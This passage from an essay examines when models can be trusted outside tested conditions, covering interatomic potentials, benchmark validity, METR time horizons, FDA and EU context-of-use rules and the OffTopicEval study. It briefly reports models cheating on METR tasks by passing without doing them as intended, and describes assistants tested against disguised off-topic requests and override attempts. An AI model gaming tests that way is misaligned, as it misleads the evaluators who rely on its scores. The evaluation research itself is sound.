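where E_slab is the energy of a thin slice of the crystal, E_bulk the energy of one repeating unit deep inside it, n the number of such units in the slice and A the area of one face. The slice has two faces, hence the 2.

The models' training data mattered more than their design. Those trained on OMat24, a large collection that includes many crystals with atoms pushed out of their resting positions, had average errors below 6 percent. They also picked the most stable way to end the crystal in 87 percent of cases. Another measure is

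R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the DFT value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the DFT values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The models trained on OMat24 scored above 0.88. A model trained only on catalyst surfaces scored −2.562, which means that its squared errors were about three and a half times those of guessing the average every time.

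The model that failed was trained on molecules sitting on surfaces. Someone who summed up its domain in words as "surfaces" would probably have predicted the reverse result. Cleavage energy is a small difference between two large energies, one of which is the energy of the crystal's interior, and a model trained without bulk crystals has little basis for predicting that energy. OMat24's distorted crystals probably helped because they include atoms with stretched bonds and unusual surroundings, and atoms at a fresh surface also have unusual surroundings.

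### Softening

*Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (Wong and Yang, 2026) reports that machine-learned interatomic potentials tend to underpredict forces and energies outside their training data, an effect known as softening. A simulated material then resists distortion less than the real one would.

Softening resembles the muted weather forecasts, but the averaging argument doesn't apply, because a given arrangement of atoms, with a given charge and spin, has one DFT energy rather than a range of possible futures. Softening is therefore better evidence than the record-breaking weather for the claim that a learned model can fall short outside its data for reasons other than how evaluators scored it.

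Wong and Yang tested MACE-MP-0b, a potential trained only on solid crystals, on a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. Its energy error on 22 test structures was 21 meV per atom. They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training on a small amount of new data) in two ways. In the first, they simulated the liquid with the original model, used DFT to calculate energies and forces for up to 50 snapshots, and trained the model on all of them at once. In the second, they ran one simulation in stages. After each stage, they tuned the model on the snapshots and used the updated model to run the next stage.

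With 50 snapshots each, the first method halved the energy error to 10 meV per atom, and the second cut it to 6. The force errors were nearly the same for both. But simulations with the models tuned by the first method produced chemical reactions that don't exist. Wong and Yang explain that the original model is too soft and so samples the wrong arrangements, which means the correct DFT values are for arrangements the liquid would rarely take. After even one round of tuning, the model reached arrangements that the original never did. A user who relies on a model to find its own weak points may miss those in arrangements that its errors keep it from reaching.

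### From bulk crystal to atomic wire

In the liquid, the chemistry and the state of matter were both new. Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026), in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, kept the chemistry fixed and changed only the shape. Microscope images show that when two touching grains of zirconia (zirconium dioxide) separate, the neck between them thins to a wire one atom thick. As it thins, its atoms lose most of their neighbours. The researchers calculated DFT energies and forces for zirconia in five shapes (bulk crystal, slab, particle, neck and wire) and tested 26 pretrained potentials on them.

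The best model, ORB-V3, had an energy error of 6 meV per atom and a force error of 197 meV per ångström, after a correction for differences in how datasets set the zero of energy. The average force error across the models was about twice as large. Force errors were greatest for necks and wires, and even ORB-V3's was higher than researchers commonly accept for reliable simulations. The test may overstate the models' accuracy, because Zanineli and colleagues had removed every structure in which the force on any atom exceeded 3 eV per ångström, and the most strained structures are the most likely to have such forces.

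Fine-tuning on one shape reduced the errors for that shape but often increased them for others, while tuning on a mixture of shapes reduced errors overall. Extending the domain in one direction can therefore shrink it in another, so tests of the original model no longer apply to the tuned one. Ranking models by average error also didn't reliably predict which would be best at elasticity, vibrations, surface energies or the motion of the neck, the quantities a materials scientist would want.

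In a simulation, small errors can also carry a model out of its domain, even when it started well inside, because its outputs shape its next inputs. The forces a potential predicts determine the atoms' next positions, which become its next input. AI weather models likewise take their own forecast for one time as the input for the next. Mehdizadeh and Schindler cite an earlier benchmark in which three potentials with good average accuracy couldn't complete a one-nanosecond simulation of burning hydrogen.

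### Where the domain ends

The models' errors grew with distance from their training data, without a sharp cutoff and at different rates for different outputs. AI weather models did better on record cold than on record wind, and the same interatomic potential could predict energies well but forces poorly. Users therefore need a separate domain of validity for each quantity of interest, as they do with a simulation.

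Training on varied data greatly extended the range of conditions in which the models worked. Potentials trained on varied, distorted crystals predicted surfaces they had never trained on, and GraphCast apparently applied patterns from elsewhere to Dubai. But that range depended on the particular situations in the training data, and the number of examples, elements or regions was not a reliable guide to it. The potentials performed poorly once a zirconia crystal became a wire, even though zirconia contains just two common elements. A label such as "surfaces" or "record heat" can make a model seem either more or less reliable than it is.

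Researchers can make a proper validation statement about a general-purpose model. For instance, a model trained on OMat24 predicts the cleavage energy of simple surfaces of metallic compounds to within about 6 percent of DFT on average. This statement specifies a quantity, an accuracy and a set of conditions, as the National Research Council asks. A user can see that it doesn't extend to wires.

A user who needs the wire can also measure the error there. Wong and Yang checked each of their simulations by recalculating a snapshot with DFT every 50 trillionths of a second of simulated time. This takes a lot of computation, but far less than running the whole simulation with DFT, and it tests the model on the arrangements of atoms the user cares about. Weather forecasters can check a forecast only after the event, and they may get 28 cases a year for the deepest records. In both fields, though,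 people can eventually measure the model's error because they agreed beforehand on what it should predict.

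## Can results on tested tasks predict performance on untested ones?

A materials scientist can check a potential against DFT, but someone who asks a language model to draft a reply to a complaint usually has no such check, and nobody has tested the model on that particular complaint. A language model's domain of validity would have to be a range of tasks in which good results on the tested ones justify relying on the model for the rest. Most of the evidence for defining such a range comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

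### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare a benchmark to an intelligence test. A job applicant answers some questions and gets a score, from which an employer concludes how well the applicant would do the job. The score describes only how the applicant did on those questions. The employer's conclusion also depends on an assumption that the questions have something to do with the job. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as

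M(F) ∧ A → I

We can infer how a set of models will perform on untested tasks from their measured scores only by making assumptions. If an assumption is false, the scores are still correct, but the inference no longer follows from them.

Their procedure comes from validity theory, which psychologists developed to justify conclusions drawn from test scores. Researchers first state the inference they want to draw. They then list conditions under which it would be valid, and look for evidence for and against each condition. Lastly, they narrow the inference to what the evidence supports and go through the steps again. A claim about untested tasks usually combines several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions:

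| Inference | What it claims | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new questions from the same source | The model is independent of the test questions, and there are enough of them, drawn independently from one source |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and different scoring rules tell a similar story |
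| Conceptualisation | The score describes the task in general, such as classifying images | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, and the scoring rule reflects what it means to do it well |

The guarantee from held-out tests covers only the first row. The other two rows need evidence from other benchmarks and an argument about what the task is.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the steps to ImageNet. Extrapolation works for rankings. In one study, 16 models trained on ImageNet kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification problems. Accuracy does not extrapolate, as the remade test sets showed. Conceptualisation is also a problem, because about 20 percent of the pictures have several plausible labels but only one official label. The ImageNet challenge therefore lets a classifier make five guesses and accepts any that matches. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer,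 a classifier that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would be marked correct. One that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would be marked wrong, even if the picture showed the dog in a street.

ImageNet scores are good evidence of which classifiers are better at classifying images, but not of how often a classifier will be right on other images. The ranking is enough to track a research field's progress.

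### Testing for capabilities

Researchers often want to attribute capabilities to language models that are broader and less definite than image classification, such as legal reasoning or a theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe). For these, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions. A theory must explain what the capability is and how it relates to others, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with the capability. They think these conditions are hard to meet, since psychologists have struggled for decades to meet them in people, and it is unclear whether anything inside a language model is comparable to human cognition.

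According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. At the time, researchers were using collections such as GLUE to measure general language ability. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes GLUE as an average of scores on nine older tests, one of which asks whether a film review is positive. Raji and colleagues' argument predates today's chat assistants, but better models don't refute it because it is about what a test can show. Freiesleben and Zezulka also find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support grand claims about artificial intelligence, since the US defence research agency DARPA promoted benchmarks in the late 1980s to replace such claims with measurable progress on narrow problems.

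*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers meet conditions like these. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78 percent of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

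Their findings on sampling matter most for untested tasks, because the held-out guarantee depends on random draws. Only 17 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 39 percent relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which candidates sit without calculators, so examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers.

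Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting. This makes it hard to tell how well scores apply to actual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

The percentages in Bean and colleagues' review are uncertain. Two experts reading the same article agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks published since 2024 and tests that companies run privately. But even large corrections would leave random sampling and real-world tasks in the minority.

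### Predicting success question by question

Even a well-designed benchmark gives only an average, while a user wants to know about the request in front of them.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to give questions the axes that free text lacks. They defined 18 scales, most of them for abilities and areas of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and natural science. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale, according to how much it demands. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble if Anne moved it while Sally was out might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

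Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Both can make a question harder without demanding more ability. An unusual question is less likely to have appeared in the model's training data, and a model is more likely to make a mistake in ten easy sums than in one. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Written rubrics define the levels so that people can apply them, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did most of the rating. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on all the questions and measured how each model's success rate fell as the demand on a scale rose. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, so abilities and demands are in the same units.

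This helps to explain scores that otherwise look inconsistent. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K and 13.3 percent on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard OlymMATH questions require levels around 4 and sometimes 5. "Mathematical reasoning" is therefore a poor description of where this model works, as "surfaces" was for interatomic potentials.

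The scales can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to have a wide range of fairly high levels on the scales it is supposed to cover and low levels on the others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended on how well a model could scan the text it was given. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and a few benchmarks might have passed with more lenient ones.

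To predict results on unseen questions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model. The program uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They judged it mainly by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does a benchmark average, because it gives every question the same chance.

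They compared their program with two others that work from the question's text. One uses an embedding, and the other is a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. The preprint that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) released under the same title gives the full results, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| What the program had to predict | From demand levels | From embeddings | With a fine-tuned language model |
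|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar benchmarks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predict no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar benchmarks, but they do better when the questions are unlike those used to train the program. The embedding program does no better than a coin toss on new benchmarks, which supports the earlier doubt about measuring distances between texts. For GPT-4o it scored 0.40, so its predictions were more often the wrong way round. The demand levels hold up better because people chose them using ideas about what makes questions hard, somewhat as engineers use physics to identify the Reynolds number as relevant.

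An AUROC of 0.75 means that the program puts one in four such pairs in the wrong order. That could help a company decide which answers a person should check, but it falls far short of the margin of error an engineer would attach to a prediction. The program was better at estimating how many questions a model would get right. On new benchmarks, its probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

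The predictions also got worse for some of the strongest models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar benchmarks to 0.83 on new ones. For o1, a more accurate OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because their benchmarks demand different combinations of abilities, so withholding a benchmark leaves a gap in the data. They also had too few very hard questions, so the program had few failures by the best models to learn from. They expect that more varied questions would make predictions as good on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but haven't shown this.

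If the second explanation is right, prediction will keep getting harder as models improve, unless the tests get harder too. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are well behind today's. The new tasks in their study are also benchmarks, with questions written to be easy to score. They acknowledge that more open-ended tasks, or tasks in which a model acts as an agent, may need better automatic grading.

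A narrower problem is to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it, which saves computing. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which such methods failed for the most capable models, even though the untested questions came from the same benchmark as the tested ones. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of Zhou and colleagues' scales to choose which questions to keep. Choosing questions carefully may help, but not if the benchmark contains too few questions that the best models get wrong.

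### What users infer

Most users would judge whether a model can handle a request from what they have seen it do, rather than by rating the request on 18 scales. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing what it gets right or wrong. The examples cover 79 tasks from two broad benchmark collections.

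People generalised consistently enough that language-processing methods could predict their judgements, but the models' successes didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that users have 100 questions, and that they gain one point from each right answer and lose ten from each wrong one. A weak model can answer 30 of the questions. Users trust it with only the ten easiest, which it gets right, so they gain 10 points. A strong model can answer 85. Having seen it solve hard problems, users trust it with 80 questions, and it gets 70 right and 10 wrong. They gain 70 points from the right answers and lose 100 from the wrong ones, for a net loss of 30.

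People's abilities tend to go together. Somebody who can do calculus can nearly always add, so it's sensible to trust them with a sum. Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve very hard university-level problems yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. A user who assumes the human pattern is therefore extrapolating to models with a theory that describes people.

Vafa and colleagues tested older models, so the size of the effect may be different now. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the effect, but people may also trust them more, which could increase it. Only repeating the study on current models would show which influence is larger.

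### Running out of hard tasks

In Zhou and colleagues' study, a shortage of hard questions made predictions less accurate. The same shortage can leave a measurement without an upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, arranges tasks along a single axis, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

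Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's time horizon is one of the closest things language models have to a validation domain in the engineering sense, because it places tested tasks along a measurable axis, the time they take a person. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

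Five tasks are too few to determine the curve at that length. If a model completed three of them, its true success rate on tasks like those could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. Any figure well beyond 16 hours therefore depends mostly on the results for shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, just as the estimated error of the 6 MPa nozzle depended on assuming a straight line. Even within the tested range, a correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

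Engineers usually run out of validation data because they want to use a simulation in harsher conditions, but here the tests ran out because the foundation models improved. Extending the tested range requires writing tasks that take days and finding skilled people to do them, and the models may improve again before those tasks are ready.

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't regard them as robust. The estimates depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Unlike timing a falling ball, estimating a horizon requires an evaluator to decide how to score such attempts. The evaluator could count them as failures or leave them out, and the same runs would then give different horizons.

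Two tasks that each take a person ten hours may also demand quite different abilities, much as the golf ball and the baseball had different surfaces. A time horizon measured mostly on software tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on ten hours of legal work unless somebody can show that the two kinds of work are alike in the ways that affect its performance.

### Breadth as evidence

One might reply that this is too pessimistic, since language models do well on a wide variety of tasks, many of which their developers never had in mind. On this view, a model that can pass law exams, write software and translate poetry will probably manage the next task too.

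There is a good statistical argument that results on tested tasks can predict performance on untested ones, and it needs no theory of intelligence. Suppose that the 63 tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study and the next task a user brings were all random draws from one large collection. The chance that the model would do worse on the next task than on every one of the 63 would be at most 1 in 64, or less than 2 percent. This is the reasoning behind conformal prediction, with tasks in place of chemical compounds. Under this assumption, the more tasks a model has handled well, the less likely it is to fail badly on the next.

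The argument depends on tasks being drawn at random, but benchmark designers choose tasks that are available and easy to score. A user's task may be missing from the benchmarks because it is long, or because it depends on things that only the user knows. Developers also prepare for the tests. According to König and colleagues, a range of evidence suggests that the training data of newer models increasingly reflect benchmark tasks. High scores on many benchmarks are then partly a result of developers preparing for the tests they expected, much as a tuned fluid-dynamics code agrees with the data used to tune it.

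A large number of tasks can also make the tests seem more varied than they are. In Zhou and colleagues' collection, most benchmarks required almost no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. Adding another benchmark of exam questions to such a collection gives a better estimate of abilities that are already well measured, but reveals nothing about those two.

Still, results on some tasks do help predict results on others. Predictions from the demand levels were nearly as good on new tasks as on familiar ones (0.81 against 0.84). König and colleagues also describe cases in which researchers predicted a large model's general performance from much smaller ones, once with a thousandth of the computing. Those predictions worked best for the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and had mixed success for benchmark scores. Developers can therefore be fairly confident that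 a larger model will be better overall, but much less confident about which tasks it will be better at.

Broad success would be much stronger evidence if researchers could explain it. If a few general abilities produced a model's successes, and researchers knew which abilities a new task required, they could predict the model's performance there, much as physics lets engineers predict how a ball will fall before anyone drops it. Zhou and colleagues' scales are an early attempt at such an explanation, and the decline to 0.75 on new benchmarks suggests how much is missing. For now, broad competence seems a good reason to try a model on a new task and to prefer it to one that scores lower across the board, but it is a poor reason to rely on the model without checking when a mistake would be serious.

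Stoltz and colleagues similarly argue that social scientists who use a language model to measure something must validate that measurement, whatever the model's benchmark scores. Small changes in the wording of a prompt, where a long text gets cut off, or how software extracts the answer can all change the result. They recommend small benchmarks, built for the research question, that test the whole procedure. For example, a sociologist who wants to sort newspaper articles by their attitude to immigration could label 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and compare those labels with the model's. The measured error rate would then have a margin of about 8 percentage points.

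## Can an open-ended model be confined to a stated use?

The main proposal for preserving the domain of validity is to validate each deployment and make no claim about the model as a whole. For example, a sociologist who uses a language model to label articles can check it against 300 hand-labelled ones without knowing how well it translates poetry. Engineers already treat general simulation codes this way, and regulators have made the practice a written procedure. This approach works only if somebody can state the use precisely enough to test it, and if the model then stays within that use.

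### Context of use for simulations

The written procedure comes from V&V 40, a standard that ASME published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices. It centers on the context of use, a statement of a model's specific role and scope in informing a decision. This is close to Parker's adequacy for a purpose, but V&V 40 includes steps that a company can follow.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the model risk, which combines model influence (how heavily the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). A higher risk calls for more thorough verification and validation.

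The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, recommends an extended version of this procedure to device makers in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), in slides of the same title, presents it for the agency in nine steps, with the example of a device that has to withstand repeated squeezing:

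1. The company states a question about the real world, such as whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst squeezing it is likely to meet. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad.
2. It states the context of use. Here it will combine simulations with physical fatigue tests to estimate the device's safety factors.
3. It assesses the model risk.
4. It chooses what evidence to collect from eight categories, which include checks of the code, bench tests and results in living subjects.
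5. For each kind of evidence, it defines levels of rigour and picks one that suits the risk. A bench test might use one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
6. Before doing the work, it explains why the planned evidence would be enough.
7. It carries out the plan.
8. It judges whether the evidence it actually obtained is enough.
9. It reports on the model's credibility separately from the results of the simulation.

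Because the company commits itself before it sees any results, it can't easily retune the model after a bad test, as the hydrologists did.

Even when the context of use is precise, the tests usually differ from the use. Engineers who want to know how much an implant heats a patient's tissue during an MRI scan may have to test their simulation on a phantom, a container of salt water with the implant inside. The equations for the electromagnetic field and the properties of the implant are the same in the phantom and the patient. The shape of the body and the path of the implant's wire are different, so the engineers have to argue for each difference that the model still applies. Engineers have no such list of what stays the same for a learned model. The FDA's simulation guidance covers models built from physics or other first principles, and the first-principles part of hybrid models, but not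 purely statistical or learned models.

### Context of use for AI

The agency proposed a counterpart for learned models in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps, and the agency credits V&V 40 for the ideas behind the first three, which are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the model risk. It works through them for two invented drugs:

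| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Role of the AI model | Sorts participants into low and high risk from their baseline characteristics and lab values | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample of vials from each batch |
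| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

A wrong decision would be serious for either drug. Drug B's model carries less risk only because somebody also measures the vials by another method.

In the fourth step, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility. It describes the model, its data and training, and a test on data that developers didn't use, perhaps from a different clinical trial. It has to explain why the test data resemble the conditions of use and give confidence intervals for all performance figures. In the last three steps, the company carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

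The fourth step uses the statistics of an ordinary held-out test. Suppose the maker of Drug A has to show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of the participants the model sends home would have the reaction. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no reactions among n such participants would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. The company therefore needs about 300 independent participants whom the model labels low-risk, with no reactions among them. A precise context of use can make a general model as testable as a narrow one, because this number is the same for a regression on five lab values and for a language model that reads the participants' notes, provided that the only possible answers are "low" and "high".

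If the evidence falls short, the FDA says the company can improve the model, test it more rigorously, add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, put controls in place, or revise or reject the context of use. So a company can often still deploy a model by claiming less for it.

One way to claim less is to have a person check the output. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has recently relaxed its oversight of some tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. How much this helps depends on how independent the review is. The staff who measure Drug B's vials do so without looking at the model's answer, but a doctor who finds a fluent summary plausible may have checked very little. In its draft on drugs, the agency asks companies to test the person and the model together if a person is part of the process.

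The procedure fits open-ended models less well. Companies have to specify what data any pre-trained model was trained on, and a company that builds on a commercial language model may not know. The draft also excludes uses that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, such as help with writing a regulatory submission, and these make up much of what people do with chat assistants.

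The FDA has finalized its simulation guidance, but its proposal for AI in drug decisions has remained a draft for well over a year. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as a draft in February 2026, and the US health department's database still listed it as one in July. Work on a general standard has also been slow. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems to a vote that closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to committee in October.

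### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles state the intended use as an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work properly, such as the type of road and the weather. A car that can safely drive itself on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in heavy rain, so its maker doesn't claim that it is safe in those conditions.

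Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes defining such domains for general models too. At the time, most assessments audited a model's general properties without specifying where it would be used. Khlaaf considers this intractable because a general model has too many applications, each with its own risks. In aviation, by comparison, authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Similarly, people who deploy a general model in many fields should assess its risks separately for each intended use.

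Khlaaf's scheme describes a use under five headings. For a hospital that summarises discharge letters, they might be filled in as follows:

- application: human health
- users and agents: the doctor who signs the summary, the patient it describes and the company that supplies the model
- vector, meaning the routes by which harm could enter or spread: the records system that supplies the letters and the screen that displays the summaries
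- protected characteristics: the patients' age, sex, ethnicity and language
- assets: the confidential records

Assessors go through the headings and their combinations, list the hazards, and multiply the likelihood of each hazard by its severity. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood, because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The scheme therefore helps a hospital notice that summaries might be worse for patients whose letters are in a second language, but the hospital still needs a test to find out how often that happens.

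The analogy with cars has another weakness. A car can check whether it is within its operational design domain while driving, by comparing its position with a map and detecting rain with its sensors, and it can stop or ask a person to take over if conditions change. The text a language model receives usually carries no reliable sign of who wrote it or what they will do with the answer. Khlaaf's headings describe a deployment well, but most of them can't be checked from the input.

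### Purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, draws a similar line between a model and its use. Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions given in the instructions. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, so the Act defines it by the wide range of tasks it can perform and gives its developers separate duties.

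*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, explains the distinction between a general-purpose model and a general-purpose system. The model is the trained artefact, such as GPT-4. The system is that model inside an application, such as ChatGPT or a specialised tool built for one organisation. Under the Act, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become its legal provider, with the duties that follow. This makes whoever chooses the use responsible for it, much as the analyst who writes an input file is responsible for the calculation. The company may still lack the information about the model that it needs to carry out those duties.

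### Requalifying after a change

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter on foundation models in the US Department of Energy's work, describes a stricter version of the proposal for uses such as controlling a fusion experiment or a power grid. Before testing starts, a programme sets numerical criteria for accuracy, stability and speed on a specific task in a specific operating regime. The model runs against a detailed simulator, then on the actual control hardware. Next it runs in the live environment in shadow mode, meaning engineers record its outputs but nobody acts on them. It gets control only if it met the criteria in the simulator and hardware tests.

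A model that fails in one regime may still be usable in others. The National Academies would confine its use to conditions in which the validation evidence is sufficient. Elsewhere, people could use it for advice or to explore ideas until retraining, or combining it with physics-based software, makes it accurate enough. This is stricter than NASA's rule for simulations, which requires only a warning.

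Keeping the model within these limits requires a way to tell when it has left them. The National Academies want tests for unfamiliar inputs and a safe response when a test is triggered, such as holding the last good setting or switching to a certified conventional controller. In a power plant, engineers can base some of these tests on measured temperatures and pressures. Schmid and colleagues found that tests based on a model's own representation are less dependable.

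Any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions requires requalification. This resembles the view that a modified code counts as a new one, and the fine-tuned zirconia potentials show why it makes sense for learned models.

The rule takes a lot of work to follow with a commercial language model, because the developer decides when to change it. If a hospital's doctors take five minutes to mark each of 1,000 summaries, they need about 83 hours in total, and they would have to repeat the work for every new version unless the developer lets the hospital keep the old one. The FDA's draft on drugs is more flexible, since the number of steps a company has to repeat depends on how large the change is and how much it affects performance. For medical devices that use AI, the agency also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes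 and how the manufacturer will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025. Such a plan works for changes the manufacturer can foresee, which may not include an update to another company's model.

### Do models keep to an assigned purpose?

A language model can answer almost any request, whereas a nozzle simulation calculates only what it was built to calculate. Validating an assistant for booking medical appointments doesn't validate its legal advice, so the assistant should refuse to give any.

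*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay within a stated use by turning each one into 21 assistants, including ones for medical scheduling, banking and human resources. Each assistant had a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) that described its role, what it should and shouldn't help with, how to refuse, and how to resist attempts to override the rules, with examples.

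Each assistant then received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 outside it. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of factual multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each off-topic question to look like a normal request to that assistant, without changing the underlying question. For example, an algebra problem for the medical scheduler might become a puzzle about appointment times. They repeated all of this in Chinese and Hindi, for a total of more than 220,000 questions per model.

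The overall score combines A, the percentage of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts, with R, the average of the percentages of plain and disguised off-topic questions that it refuses:

score = 2·A·R / (A + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. An assistant that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that accepts everything. Some of the English results for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were:

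| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |

Most models accepted nearly all the legitimate questions and had trouble mainly with the disguised ones. Mistral's model has the highest score in the table, but it refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions.

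Lei and colleagues report varied results for the 20 open-weight models they tested, though they conclude that all are "highly operationally unsafe". In English, versions of Qwen-3 that reason before answering did worse than versions that answer directly, averaging 44 against 58. But reasoning raised the 30-billion-parameter version's score from 65 to 89, the best English result of any open-weight model in the study before the researchers tried to improve the prompts.

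The best commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.1, each refusing at least 95 percent of both kinds of off-topic question. GPT-5 scored 89 because it answered more than a third of the disguised questions. Smaller commercial models had uneven results. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78 percent of the disguised questions but only 8 percent of the plain ones, which look easier. The gap between the best models and the rest suggests that the problem comes at least partly from training. All of these models predate the current generation.

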